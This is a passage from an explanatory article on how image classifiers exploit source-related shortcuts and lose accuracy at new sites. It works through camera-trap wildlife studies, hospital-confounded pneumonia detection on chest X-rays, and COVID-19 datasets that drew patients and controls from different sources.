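The WildIng model, which adds automatically generated descriptions of each picture, did better, scoring 90.7% in the Serengeti and 40.0% at the American locations. But the pretrained model it builds on already scored 37.6% at the American locations, so most of WildIng's ability to transfer to them came from the original pretraining.

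### One camera over time

Many ecologists only need a model that works at their own cameras, where they can label some pictures. Such a model doesn't have to handle new locations, but the pictures from a fixed camera still change over time. The scenery changes with the seasons, as it did in the Caltech pictures, and animals migrate. Jeon and colleagues built a benchmark, StreamTrap, to study these changes. It contains 546 cameras from 17 datasets, and each camera has more than 1,000 images taken over at least six months.

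The paper measures how much the mix of species changes at a camera by dividing its images into periods of about 30 days, taking each species' share in two consecutive periods, and adding up the absolute differences. The camera's score is the average over all pairs of consecutive periods. If coyotes fall from 90% to 50% of the animals and bobcats rise from 10% to 50%, the difference is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. One of the paper's example cameras scores 0.77 and another 0.12. At the first, the species mix changes about as much in a typical month as it did between camera A and the third camera in the two-camera example. Changes in the background add to this shift and are not included in the score.

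Jeon and colleagues first tested BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biology that can distinguish over 800,000 species, without any local training. They gave it the list of species that occur at each camera and averaged accuracy over species, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. An ecologist would have trouble predicting which group a camera will fall into, and the model's confidence correlates only moderately with its accuracy.

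The obvious next step is to fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled images from the camera. At each period, the model was trained on all the data from that camera so far and then tested on the next period. The averages for 20 cameras that spanned the range of initial accuracy were as follows.

| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
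| Ordinary fine-tuning on past images | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the improved recipe | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe, with training images from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. Change over time cannot fully explain this, because when Jeon and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to images from all periods at once, including the test period, the model still did worse than the one without fine-tuning at 214 of the 546 cameras. They point to the imbalance between species as another cause. On average, the two most common species at a camera make up 71% of its images, while the two rarest have about 49 images between them. A model can reduce its training error by favouring the common species and memorising the few pictures of the rare ones, but both lower its score on a test that counts all species equally.

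Their recipe has two parts. The first, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains only small added matrices, so that less of the pretrained knowledge is lost. The second changes the quantity that training minimises. If s(c) is the model's score for species c and n(c) is the number of training images of that species, the loss for an image of species y is

−ln [ n(y) exp s(y) / Σ n(c) exp s(c) ]

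where the sum runs over all species. The usual loss is the same without the counts. Including them amounts to adding ln n(c) to each score during training. With 900 coyotes and 100 bobcats, coyotes get a head start of ln 900 − ln 100 = ln 9 = 2.20, exactly the term that camera A contributed in the two-camera sum. As the formula already supplies that term, the model has no reason to build it into its own scores, and it can learn what the animals look like. In use, the counts disappear. Each part of the recipe alone improved accuracy by less than one point in a trial on 20 cameras, but together they helped substantially.

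The recipe helps on average, but not at every camera. At five of the 20 cameras it did worse than BioCLIP 2 without further training, and all five were among the twelve where BioCLIP 2 had done best. The large gains, up to 27 points, came at cameras where BioCLIP 2 had done badly. The test sets also favour the recipe because they contain equal numbers of each species. At a real camera where nine in ten animals are coyotes, a model that does not use this fact loses useful information, at least until the mix of species changes.

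Jeon and colleagues attribute the eight-point gap between the last two rows of the table mainly to change over time. The comparison is not exact, since the model in the last row also trained on more images, but another of their experiments also suggests that change over time matters. At eight cameras with more than a year of data, they stopped training partway through the periods and tested the model on all later ones. After a quarter of the periods, it scored 73.1%, lower than the 76.2% of the model without local training. After half it reached 77.8%, and after three quarters 82.7%. These figures cover different stretches of time, so they are not strictly comparable, but a few months of labelled pictures were evidently not enough.

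Several other adjustments, such as averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, narrowed the gap when the researchers chose the settings that gave the best results. An ecologist cannot choose settings that way, because it requires labels for future images. There is also no good way yet to decide when to update a model, and the simple rules that Jeon and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing.

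### Labels and overlap in a British comparison

A model can also be built for a region, rather than for the whole world or a single camera. A consortium of more than 50 French partners supports DeepFaune, an open classifier for European animals. Fergus fine-tuned it on 42,719 image crops of British wildlife in 28 classes and ran MegaDetector before the classifier. Fergus then compared this system, DeepFaune-UK, with SpeciesNet and the latest version of DeepFaune. The test images came from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project that had collected them separately.

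A check for identical files showed that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate images were also in the archive that had supplied the training data, 954 of them in the training set itself. Fergus removed every sequence that contained such a copy, which left 20,212 images. The copies made up only 4.8% of the candidates, but the two best models differed by less than that, so leaving the copies in could have affected the ranking. Even without them, the test is not fully external, because the volunteers who had contributed the copies may have supplied other pictures from the same cameras, and the check would have missed a resized copy. Fergus therefore also reported results for the 1,850 images from 26 contributors with no known overlap.

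The choice of labels mattered far more. DeepFaune has a single label for all squirrels and puts birds into broad groups, while SpeciesNet often gives only a family, or a label as broad as "mammal", when its confidence is low. The table gives accuracy, including empty images, under two scoring rules. The first requires the exact species, and the second accepts any answer that is correct at DeepFaune's level of detail.

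| | DeepFaune-UK | DeepFaune | SpeciesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact species | 88.8% | 56.5% | 59.0% |
| DeepFaune's coarser labels | 88.8% | 91.4% | 73.4% |
| Coarser labels, contributors with no known overlap | 90.5% | 89.9% | 79.1% |

In the first row, the regionally trained model leads by 30 points. In the second, a newer version of DeepFaune, the model Fergus started from, recognises British animals slightly better than the model he trained on them. The first row matters to someone who must tell red squirrels from grey ones, but the second is a much fairer test of how well the models cope with new locations. Even in the second row, it is uncertain which model is better. When Fergus resampled whole contributors as a stand-in for sites, the plausible range for DeepFaune's lead was −0.2 to 4.6 points, and the lead vanished among the contributors with no known overlap.

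SpeciesNet's score of 53.0% in the African test has a similar explanation. It named a species in only 57% of images but was right in 93.6% of those. In most of the other images, its answer was correct but too general to count.

A model with more species labels can also make new kinds of error. DeepFaune-UK labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that does not occur in the test images. It separated red from grey squirrels almost perfectly on crops from its training sites, but labelled all three red squirrels in the MammalWeb images as grey. This suggests that high accuracy in internal tests may not carry over to new data. Three images from one sequence are too few to establish an error rate, but a trap that acted on such labels could harm a protected animal.

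Fergus also repeated the training with only 10% of the crops, about 150 per class on average. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on the MammalWeb images under the coarser labels was 88.7%, compared with 87.9% with all the crops, a difference within the variation between runs. In the 2018 study, by contrast, a class seemed to need many more examples to reach a given error at new locations. Fergus argues that the pretrained weights already provide most of the ability to recognise animals in unfamiliar places, and that the model mainly learns from the regional images which names to use. The result may also reflect his sampling, because he drew the 10% at random within each class, which removes many near-repeats but not necessarily many sites. The experiment therefore shows that more pictures of the same kind add little, but not what more cameras would add. Fergus advises small teams to spend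 their labelling effort on new sites, new conditions and species that are easy to confuse.

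## Chest radiographs: the hospital as a clue to pneumonia

The hospital can affect a collection of X-rays in the same way that the camera affects a collection of wildlife pictures. Its scanners and staff leave recognisable traces in the images, and its patients have their own mix of diseases. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained to detect pneumonia would work at hospitals that had supplied no training data. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this before for a network that reads X-rays. They also deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease and measured the effect, which the camera-trap study of the same year did not do with cameras and species.

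### Three collections of X-rays

The study used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American institutions: the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
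| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Radiographs labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 | 14,515 | 39 |
| Prevalence of pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| How the labels were made | Software with handwritten rules | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | People reading the reports |

All the labels came from radiologists' written reports. A positive label means that the report described something consistent with pneumonia. A doctor would also need the patient's symptoms and history to diagnose pneumonia.

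Zech and colleagues give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high prevalence. Its patients were probably sicker, since most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the label meant something slightly different there.

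The classifier was DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The team chose it to match CheXNet, an earlier pneumonia detector trained on the NIH images. They trained one version on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. They assigned 70% of the patients at these two hospitals to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to the internal test, so no patient appeared in more than one set. For the pneumonia detectors, they used Indiana's images only as an external test.

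### Five comparisons

The table gives the AUC of each version on its internal test and each external test. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the AUC might vary with the choice of test images. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External test | External AUC | P value |
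|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | < 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.580 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | < 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.273 |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.001 |

The external score is lower in all five comparisons, and clearly lower in three. With only 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana test could easily miss a moderate drop, so the P values of 0.580 and 0.273 do not show that the networks did equally well there.

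A lower external score can also mean that the new hospital's images are harder to classify, so, as with the camera traps, it is better to compare two networks on the same images. On Mount Sinai's test images, the network trained there scored 0.802 and the one trained at NIH scored 0.695, a difference of 0.107. On the NIH images, the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network 0.717, a difference of 0.033, with overlapping intervals. The Mount Sinai network's score fell by 0.085 at NIH, but more than half of that drop probably occurred because the NIH test is harder for any network. The NIH network's drop of 0.055 at Mount Sinai understates its disadvantage, because the test there is easier. The comparison is still imperfect because Mount Sinai had about ten times as many pneumonia images to train on.

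The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined internal test (last row), but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. The networks trained at a single hospital scored 0.802 and 0.750 on those parts, respectively, so pooling the data had not made the network noticeably better at finding pneumonia in either hospital.

### What the hospital alone can score

After outside reviewers read the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a test of a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked each patient by the prevalence of pneumonia at their hospital. On the pooled test it achieved an AUC of 0.861, higher than either single-hospital network achieved on its internal test.

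The paper does not derive this number, but simple arithmetic on its published figures comes close to it. The trivial model gives only two scores, a high one for Mount Sinai and a low one for NIH. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of all other images that do. For the AUC, compare a random pneumonia image with a random image without pneumonia, and count a tie as half. The pneumonia image scores higher when it comes from Mount Sinai and the other comes from NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). The two tie when they come from the same hospital, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding the first probability to half the second gives

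AUC = ½(1 + a − b)

The pooled test contained 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the published prevalences, Mount Sinai supplied about 2,870 images with pneumonia and 5,520 without, and NIH about 265 with and 21,800 without. Mount Sinai therefore accounts for 91.5% of the pneumonia images but only 20.2% of the others, so the AUC is ½(1 + 0.915 − 0.202) = 0.857. The small difference from 0.861 is probably because the prevalence in Mount Sinai's test images was about 36%, as implied by the accuracy figures reported for them, rather than the 34.2% for the hospital as a whole.

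The same arithmetic explains the 0.931. A pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, can come from the two hospitals in four ways. The last column describes a hypothetical model that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and orders the images within each hospital exactly as well as the pooled network did.

| Pneumonia image from | Other image from | Share of all pairs | Hospital alone | Hospital first, then the image |
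|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | Always right | Always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | Tie | Right in 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | Tie | Right in 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| **AUC** | | | **0.857** | **0.929** |

About 73% of the pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia to an NIH patient without it, and a model that recognises the hospital gets these right without using any information about the lungs. Only a quarter of the pairs compare two patients from the same hospital, the comparison that matters to a doctor at either hospital. The imaginary model scores 0.929, almost the same as the pooled network's 0.931.

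This does not quite prove that the pooled network relied on the hospital, because a very ill patient at Mount Sinai may be easy to tell from a healthy outpatient at NIH by the lungs alone. The networks trained at one hospital indicate roughly how easy, since they could not have learned that prevalence differs between the two. They scored 0.773 (trained at NIH) and 0.862 (trained at Mount Sinai) on the pooled test. Subtracting the contribution of the same-hospital pairs shows that they ordered about 79% and 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. The pooled network ordered about 98% correctly. It was no better than they were within a hospital, so the extra 9 to 19 percentage points most plausibly came from what it had learned about the hospitals.

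The effect on a screening programme would be large. Zech and colleagues set a threshold on each test so that the network flagged 95% of the pneumonia images, then measured the share of other images it correctly left unflagged. That share was 71% on the pooled test, but with separate thresholds for each hospital it was 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH. It was also 23% at Indiana, where only about one in 77 of the flagged images had a pneumonia label. Because NIH supplied so few of the pneumonia images, a single threshold for both hospitals could also miss more than half of the NIH cases and still catch 95% of the total.

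### How a network can tell the hospitals apart

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if the hospital can be identified from the image. To test this, Zech and colleagues trained another network to predict the hospital instead of the disease, this time including some of Indiana's images in the training data. On new images, it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

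One clue to the hospital was the small metal token that radiology technicians place on or beside the patient, in the corner of the picture, to mark left and right. Each hospital has its own style of token. Maps of the image areas that most influenced the network highlighted these tokens and the corners in general. But the researchers argue that the network did not need them. They divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in exposure, image processing or file compression may leave traces all over the image.

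The grid is weaker evidence than it seems, because its regions belong to the network's last convolutional layer. Each value in that layer combines information from a wide area of the original image, so a token in the corner can affect regions far from it. Covering the corners and retraining the network would have been a more direct test.

Another network learned to tell two departments of Mount Sinai apart, using only images from portable scanners. It correctly classified all 5,805 test images from inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. People found the explanation only when they looked through the images after training. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, and the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white instead of black. The Fujifilm images also carried distinctive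 text. Anyone who compared an image from each department would have noticed the difference at once.

The department is perfectly recognisable but would barely help a model detect pneumonia. The prevalence of pneumonia was 41.1% on the wards, which supplied 28,841 portable images, and 32.8% in the emergency department, which supplied 2,235. By the formula above, a model that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51. A source is useful as a shortcut only if it is both recognisable and informative about the label. The hospital met both conditions, since the odds of a pneumonia label were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH.

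The portable scanner may be a better clue. The portable images from the two departments had a combined pneumonia prevalence of about 40%, which implies a prevalence of only 17% in the rest of Mount Sinai's images. Predicting pneumonia from this distinction alone would give an AUC of about 0.60, so even the Mount Sinai network's AUC of 0.802 on its own hospital's patients may be partly due to the equipment. Such a clue could transfer to other hospitals, because doctors everywhere use portable scanners for very ill patients, but they would learn nothing new from it. Zech and colleagues compare it to the chest drains that can indicate a collapsed lung.

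### Changing the prevalence on purpose

NIH and Mount Sinai differ in many ways besides prevalence. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five artificial training collections from the two hospitals. Each collection had 10,000 patients from each hospital, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and equal prevalence in men and women. Only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The team trained a network on each collection and tested it first on new patients with the same division, then on Indiana's images.

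The column for the hospital alone again comes from the formula and not from the paper.

| Collection | Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| NIH Mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
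| MSH Mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| MSH Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

On the balanced collection, where the hospital was no clue to the disease, the network did about equally well on the internal test and at Indiana. The internal score rose as the hospital became more informative, whichever hospital had the higher prevalence, and all four unbalanced collections gave significantly higher internal scores than the balanced one. The size of the rise is also consistent with the network using the hospital as a clue. A model that ranked all patients from the high-prevalence hospital first, and was as good within each hospital as the balanced network was overall, would score about 0.87 on the two severely unbalanced collections, where the actual scores were 0.849 and 0.899.

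This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The hospitals, the scanners and the amount of data stayed the same, and changing only the sampling raised the internal score by up to 0.16. Drawing more of the pneumonia cases from one hospital also changes what the cases look like, but that would not explain why the score rose whichever hospital supplied more of them.

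### Did the shortcut make the networks worse?

At Indiana, by contrast, all four unbalanced networks scored lower than the balanced one, by between 0.03 and 0.09. The evidence that the imbalance harmed their performance there is much weaker than the evidence that it inflated the internal scores. The P values that the paper reports for Indiana compare each network's internal score with its own external score, not the balanced network with an unbalanced one on Indiana's images. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, even for the balanced and MSH Severe collections. Since all five networks were tested on the same images, a paired test could have detected a smaller difference than the intervals suggest, but the paper does not report one.

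Of the networks trained on the full data, the pooled one could make the most use of the shortcut, but it also had the highest score at Indiana. It scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the Mount Sinai network and 0.725 for the NIH one. The intervals overlap here too, so pooling may not have helped. Pooling made the internal test far too optimistic, but nobody has shown from these data that it made the network worse. A team that rejected the pooled network because its score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana might have ended up with a poorer detector.

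A network can use the hospital as a shortcut without lowering its AUC at a new hospital. If it adds a fixed amount to the score of every image it recognises as coming from Mount Sinai, the order of the images within each hospital stays the same, and so does the AUC there. The model in the two-camera example did this, and kept an AUC of 0.80 at the third camera while its accuracy fell sharply. The ranking at Indiana would suffer only if the network mistook some of Indiana's images for Mount Sinai's and others for NIH's, or if it had learned less about pneumonia because the hospital was an easier clue. Both are possible, and the lower scores of the unbalanced networks may be a sign of them.

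A network's probabilities can be wrong even when it ranks images well. Zech and colleagues plotted how often pneumonia occurred against the probability that each network predicted. The slope should be 1, but it was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai. Each network was trained at only one hospital and could not have learned a difference between hospitals, so this failure can occur without a shortcut. A network trained where a third of the images are positive will predict far too much pneumonia where only 1% are. Doctors who acted on its probabilities would be badly misled, and the AUC would not reveal the problem.

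The labels limit what any of these scores can show. If the same shadow on the lung counts as pneumonia at Mount Sinai and not at NIH, there is concept shift between the hospitals, and a network that predicts the labels correctly by taking the hospital into account has learned how the labelling software behaves as well as what the disease looks like. Label errors also limit the score a perfect detector could reach, and that limit may differ between hospitals. A later study suggests that errors are common in the NIH labels. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, asked a radiologist whether a named finding was present in each of 480 chest radiographs from six public datasets. The dataset's label matched the radiologist's answer for only 63% of the NIH images, compared with 86% for a Vietnamese dataset. The check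 included just 71 NIH images, and two radiologists who read the same 150 images agreed on only 74% of them, so part of the mismatch reflects how hard the images are to read. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat the NIH network's 0.750 as a pure measure of how well it detected pneumonia.

### Beer, beans and knees

The hospital can help to predict any label whose frequency differs between hospitals, even one with no medical connection to the image. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) demonstrated this with deliberately absurd labels in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a National Institutes of Health study, to predict whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans, and the networks did better than chance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*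 (2026), an article about the language people use for AI, describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. It also mentions that the networks produced spurious saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that led to a prediction. Such a map can look like an explanation even when nothing in the knee is related to the label.

Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as saying that their models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". According to Dartmouth Health, where they work, the networks relied on confounding variables such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If patients at one clinic eat more refried beans than patients at another, a network that recognises the clinic can use that to help predict their diet. Networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.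 The team tried to remove such clues but had only marginal success, because the networks learned other patterns instead.

Some successful predictions of this kind may not depend on the equipment, because a knee X-ray may reveal something about a person's sex, age or weight, which are related to what people drink. That would be a real correlation in the population, not a collection artefact. In both cases, a researcher who trusted the score could report a link between knees and beer that has nothing to do with knees. The danger is greater with pneumonia, because everyone expects a link between the lungs and the disease, so a good score raises no suspicion.

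### Scanner and institution in current models

The 2018 networks were trained on data from a few hospitals at a time. Developers now often start from a foundation model and train only a small classifier on its features, the list of numbers it produces from an image. If those features contain information about the scanner, every classifier built on them can use it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts in medical images, warns that a shortcut encoded in a pretrained model can spread this way to many tasks.

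Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured how much of this information current models retain. They used 18 public models and 20,000 chest radiographs from an American collection covering 79 sites in three health systems. For each model, they trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that take only the model's features as input. One probe identified the scanner's manufacturer and the other identified the institution. They tested the probes on patients who were not in the probes' training data.

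| | Number of classes | Always guessing the most common one | Probe, average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | 15 | 31.9% | 85.7% |
| Institution | 37 | 20.3% | 46.6% |

Only two of the 18 models were built specifically for chest radiographs. Seven were built for microscope images of tissue, and others for ordinary photographs. A model can therefore retain traces of the scanner without having learned about scanners from X-rays, because general-purpose features are enough to tell most manufacturers apart.

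The newer probes identified the institution less accurately than the network in the 2018 study, which was almost always right, but the tasks were very different. Zech and colleagues trained a whole network to distinguish three collections, each with its own history of storage and processing. The newer probes could use only the features the models had already extracted, and had to distinguish 37 institutions that belonged to just three health systems and may have shared equipment. Their accuracy of 46.6% is still more than twice that of guessing, so the features contain information about the institution, but a pneumonia classifier built on them would not necessarily use it.

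The 2026 study also compared the models with one another. For each radiograph, the researchers listed the ten others that one model represented as most similar, then counted how many were also on a second model's list. The overlap was much larger for some radiographs than for others. A radiograph's dataset accounted for 48% of this variation, and its medical findings accounted for 10%. This is indirect evidence, because it concerns agreement between models and not the diagnoses they would give. But it resembles a result from 2018, when Zech and colleagues found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in their network's features than pneumonia did.

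Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, also seem to retain traces of the source. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained probes on features of images from OpenI, a public release of the Indiana radiographs, and could identify which part of the collection an image came from. OpenI does not record the hospital, so they used folder names instead, and they stress that a folder may not correspond to a hospital or a scanner. Their result is therefore much weaker evidence than the manufacturer probes, but it suggests that the Indiana images, which the 2018 study treated as a single source, are not uniform.

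Better data can make the loss at new hospitals small. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system trained on 874,858 chest radiographs from one hospital in Bangkok. Its mean AUC over nine conditions, which do not include pneumonia as such, was 0.994 on the internal test and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 other Thai hospitals. The developers had left portable images out of the training data, which removes one of the clues present in Mount Sinai's images, and radiologists had checked every label in both tests. Half of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the system, so an independent test would be welcome. Although the AUC fell by only 0.024, the shortfall from a perfect score grew fivefold, from 0.006 to 0.030. An average over 13 hospitals could also hide one where the system does badly.

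Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that results varied widely between datasets. They trained classifiers for 14 findings on radiographs from a Boston hospital, describing each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images. The AUC was 0.077 lower on a Stanford dataset and 0.040 lower on the NIH images than on new patients from Boston, but almost unchanged on one Spanish and one Vietnamese dataset. The largest drop, 0.151, was on another Vietnamese dataset, of children's X-rays, where both the patients' bodies and the scanners differ.

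## COVID-19 datasets: patients and controls from different sources

In the pneumonia study, both hospitals supplied images with and without the disease, so the hospital predicted the disease well, but not perfectly. Many of the COVID-19 datasets that researchers assembled in 2020 took X-rays of patients from one source and X-rays of controls (people without COVID-19) from another. A model could classify every image in such a dataset correctly by recognising its source.

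A model that uses only the source of an image has an AUC of ½(1 + a − b), which is 0.857 for the two hospitals. If every positive image comes from one source and every control from another, then a = 1 and b = 0, and the AUC is exactly 1, whatever the disease looks like. In the two-camera sum, the same separation would increase the camera's term from 2.20 to infinity, so no feature of the animal could outweigh it.

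No source in such a dataset has both patients and controls, so researchers can't detect the problem by measuring how well a network does within each source, as Zech and colleagues could within each hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that training a network to ignore the source doesn't help either, because source and label coincide perfectly and any feature that predicts the label also predicts the source. They call this worst-case confounding. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where they work, they suspected it because there was so little training data for such a new disease.

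### How researchers assembled the collections

In early 2020, some places did not have enough RT-PCR tests, the standard test for COVID-19. Chest X-rays are quick and cheap, but two European radiology societies strongly advised against using them as a first-line test. Reading them with few false alarms took a radiologist with more than ten years' experience, according to *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022). This made software that could read them appealing.

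Older archives had no COVID-19 images, so Cohen and colleagues set up a public GitHub repository of images gathered from figures in scientific papers and from other web pages. The version that DeGrave and colleagues used had only 408 radiographs from 262 patients. Developers took controls from existing collections, such as the NIH images from the pneumonia study or a set of 5,863 children's X-rays from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

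Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that many papers used images of children aged between one and five as controls for adult patients, usually without mentioning the children's age. A network trained on such data may only be distinguishing children from adults. Narin and colleagues, for example, combined 50 images from the COVID-19 repository with 50 healthy controls from the Kaggle set and reported 98% accuracy.

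The sources differed in more than age. Scientific papers tend to show severe or unusual cases, and their figures may include arrows pointing to the abnormality. Many public images had also been compressed, which can leave a different trace in each source. Roberts and colleagues also describe "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine other datasets under a new name. Developers who used several of these together could unknowingly train and test on the same images.

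### Recognising a dataset without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested how much a network could learn from the parts of an X-ray outside the lungs. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide. This covers 69% of a square image and hides most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify which of four datasets an image came from: the COVID-19 repository, the NIH collection, the children's X-rays or CheXpert, another large collection.

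The AUC was 0.999 for each pair of the three older datasets. The COVID-19 images were almost as easy to separate from the others, with AUCs of 0.928 against NIH, 0.987 against CheXpert and 0.993 against the children's X-rays. As far as the records allowed, Maguolo and Nanni put all COVID-19 images uploaded by the same doctor in either the training set or the test set, so the network could not succeed just by recognising that doctor's equipment.

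The network nonetheless assigned only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images to the right dataset. Doctors around the world had contributed these images, and Maguolo and Nanni suspect that the images share no distinctive look. A network could instead learn what the control datasets look like and classify everything else as COVID-19.

Their second experiment supports this. They again hid the lungs, but trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from controls. The test controls came from a dataset that had supplied no training images. The AUC fell to 0.68 with NIH controls and 0.62 with CheXpert controls. With the children's X-rays it was 0.36, so the network usually ranked a child's X-ray as more likely to show COVID-19 than an actual COVID-19 image. It labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19. At a new hospital, where every image comes from an unfamiliar source, a model with this rule could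 label almost every patient as having COVID-19.

The black square test shows that the shortcut was available, but published networks may not have used it, because a network given the whole image might rely on the lungs instead. The edges of the image also contain some information about the patient, such as the size of a child's body, so the equipment alone does not explain success without the lungs.

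### What the networks used

DeGrave and colleagues examined networks trained on whole images. They used DenseNet-121, the same design as in the pneumonia study, and built two datasets.

| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 images | 408, from publications and websites | 1,596, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain |
| Controls | 112,120, from the NIH Clinical Center | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

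Dataset I imitates the collections other developers had used. A network trained on it did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half its predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means AUC above chance, halving it would lower a perfect AUC of 1 to 0.75.

Dataset II was meant to be a fairer collection, because its patients and controls came from the same region and one research team published both sets. Networks trained on it also did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset. The patients and controls still came from separate repositories, collected over different periods, so this result shows that taking both from one region is not enough, but it doesn't show that careful matching fails.

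DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models generalised no better. The definition of a positive image might also have differed between the datasets. Images in publications usually show visible disease, whereas in Valencia a positive laboratory test was enough, even if the X-ray looked normal. The team therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

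The researchers made saliency maps to see what the networks relied on. These highlighted the lungs in some images, but also left–right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Since such maps can mislead, the researchers also altered the images directly, swapping the left–right markers between a COVID-19 image and a control. The control's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, while the COVID-19 image's fell by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the COVID-19 image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the control's more.

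Moving a control's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. Effects measured on individual images may not be typical in size, but they are direct evidence that details with no medical meaning could change the model's prediction.

The researchers also trained generative networks to make control images look like COVID-19 images, and the reverse. These networks changed the markers and borders, but they also made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the other class. The datasets therefore contained real signs of disease that the networks could use, as well as shortcuts.

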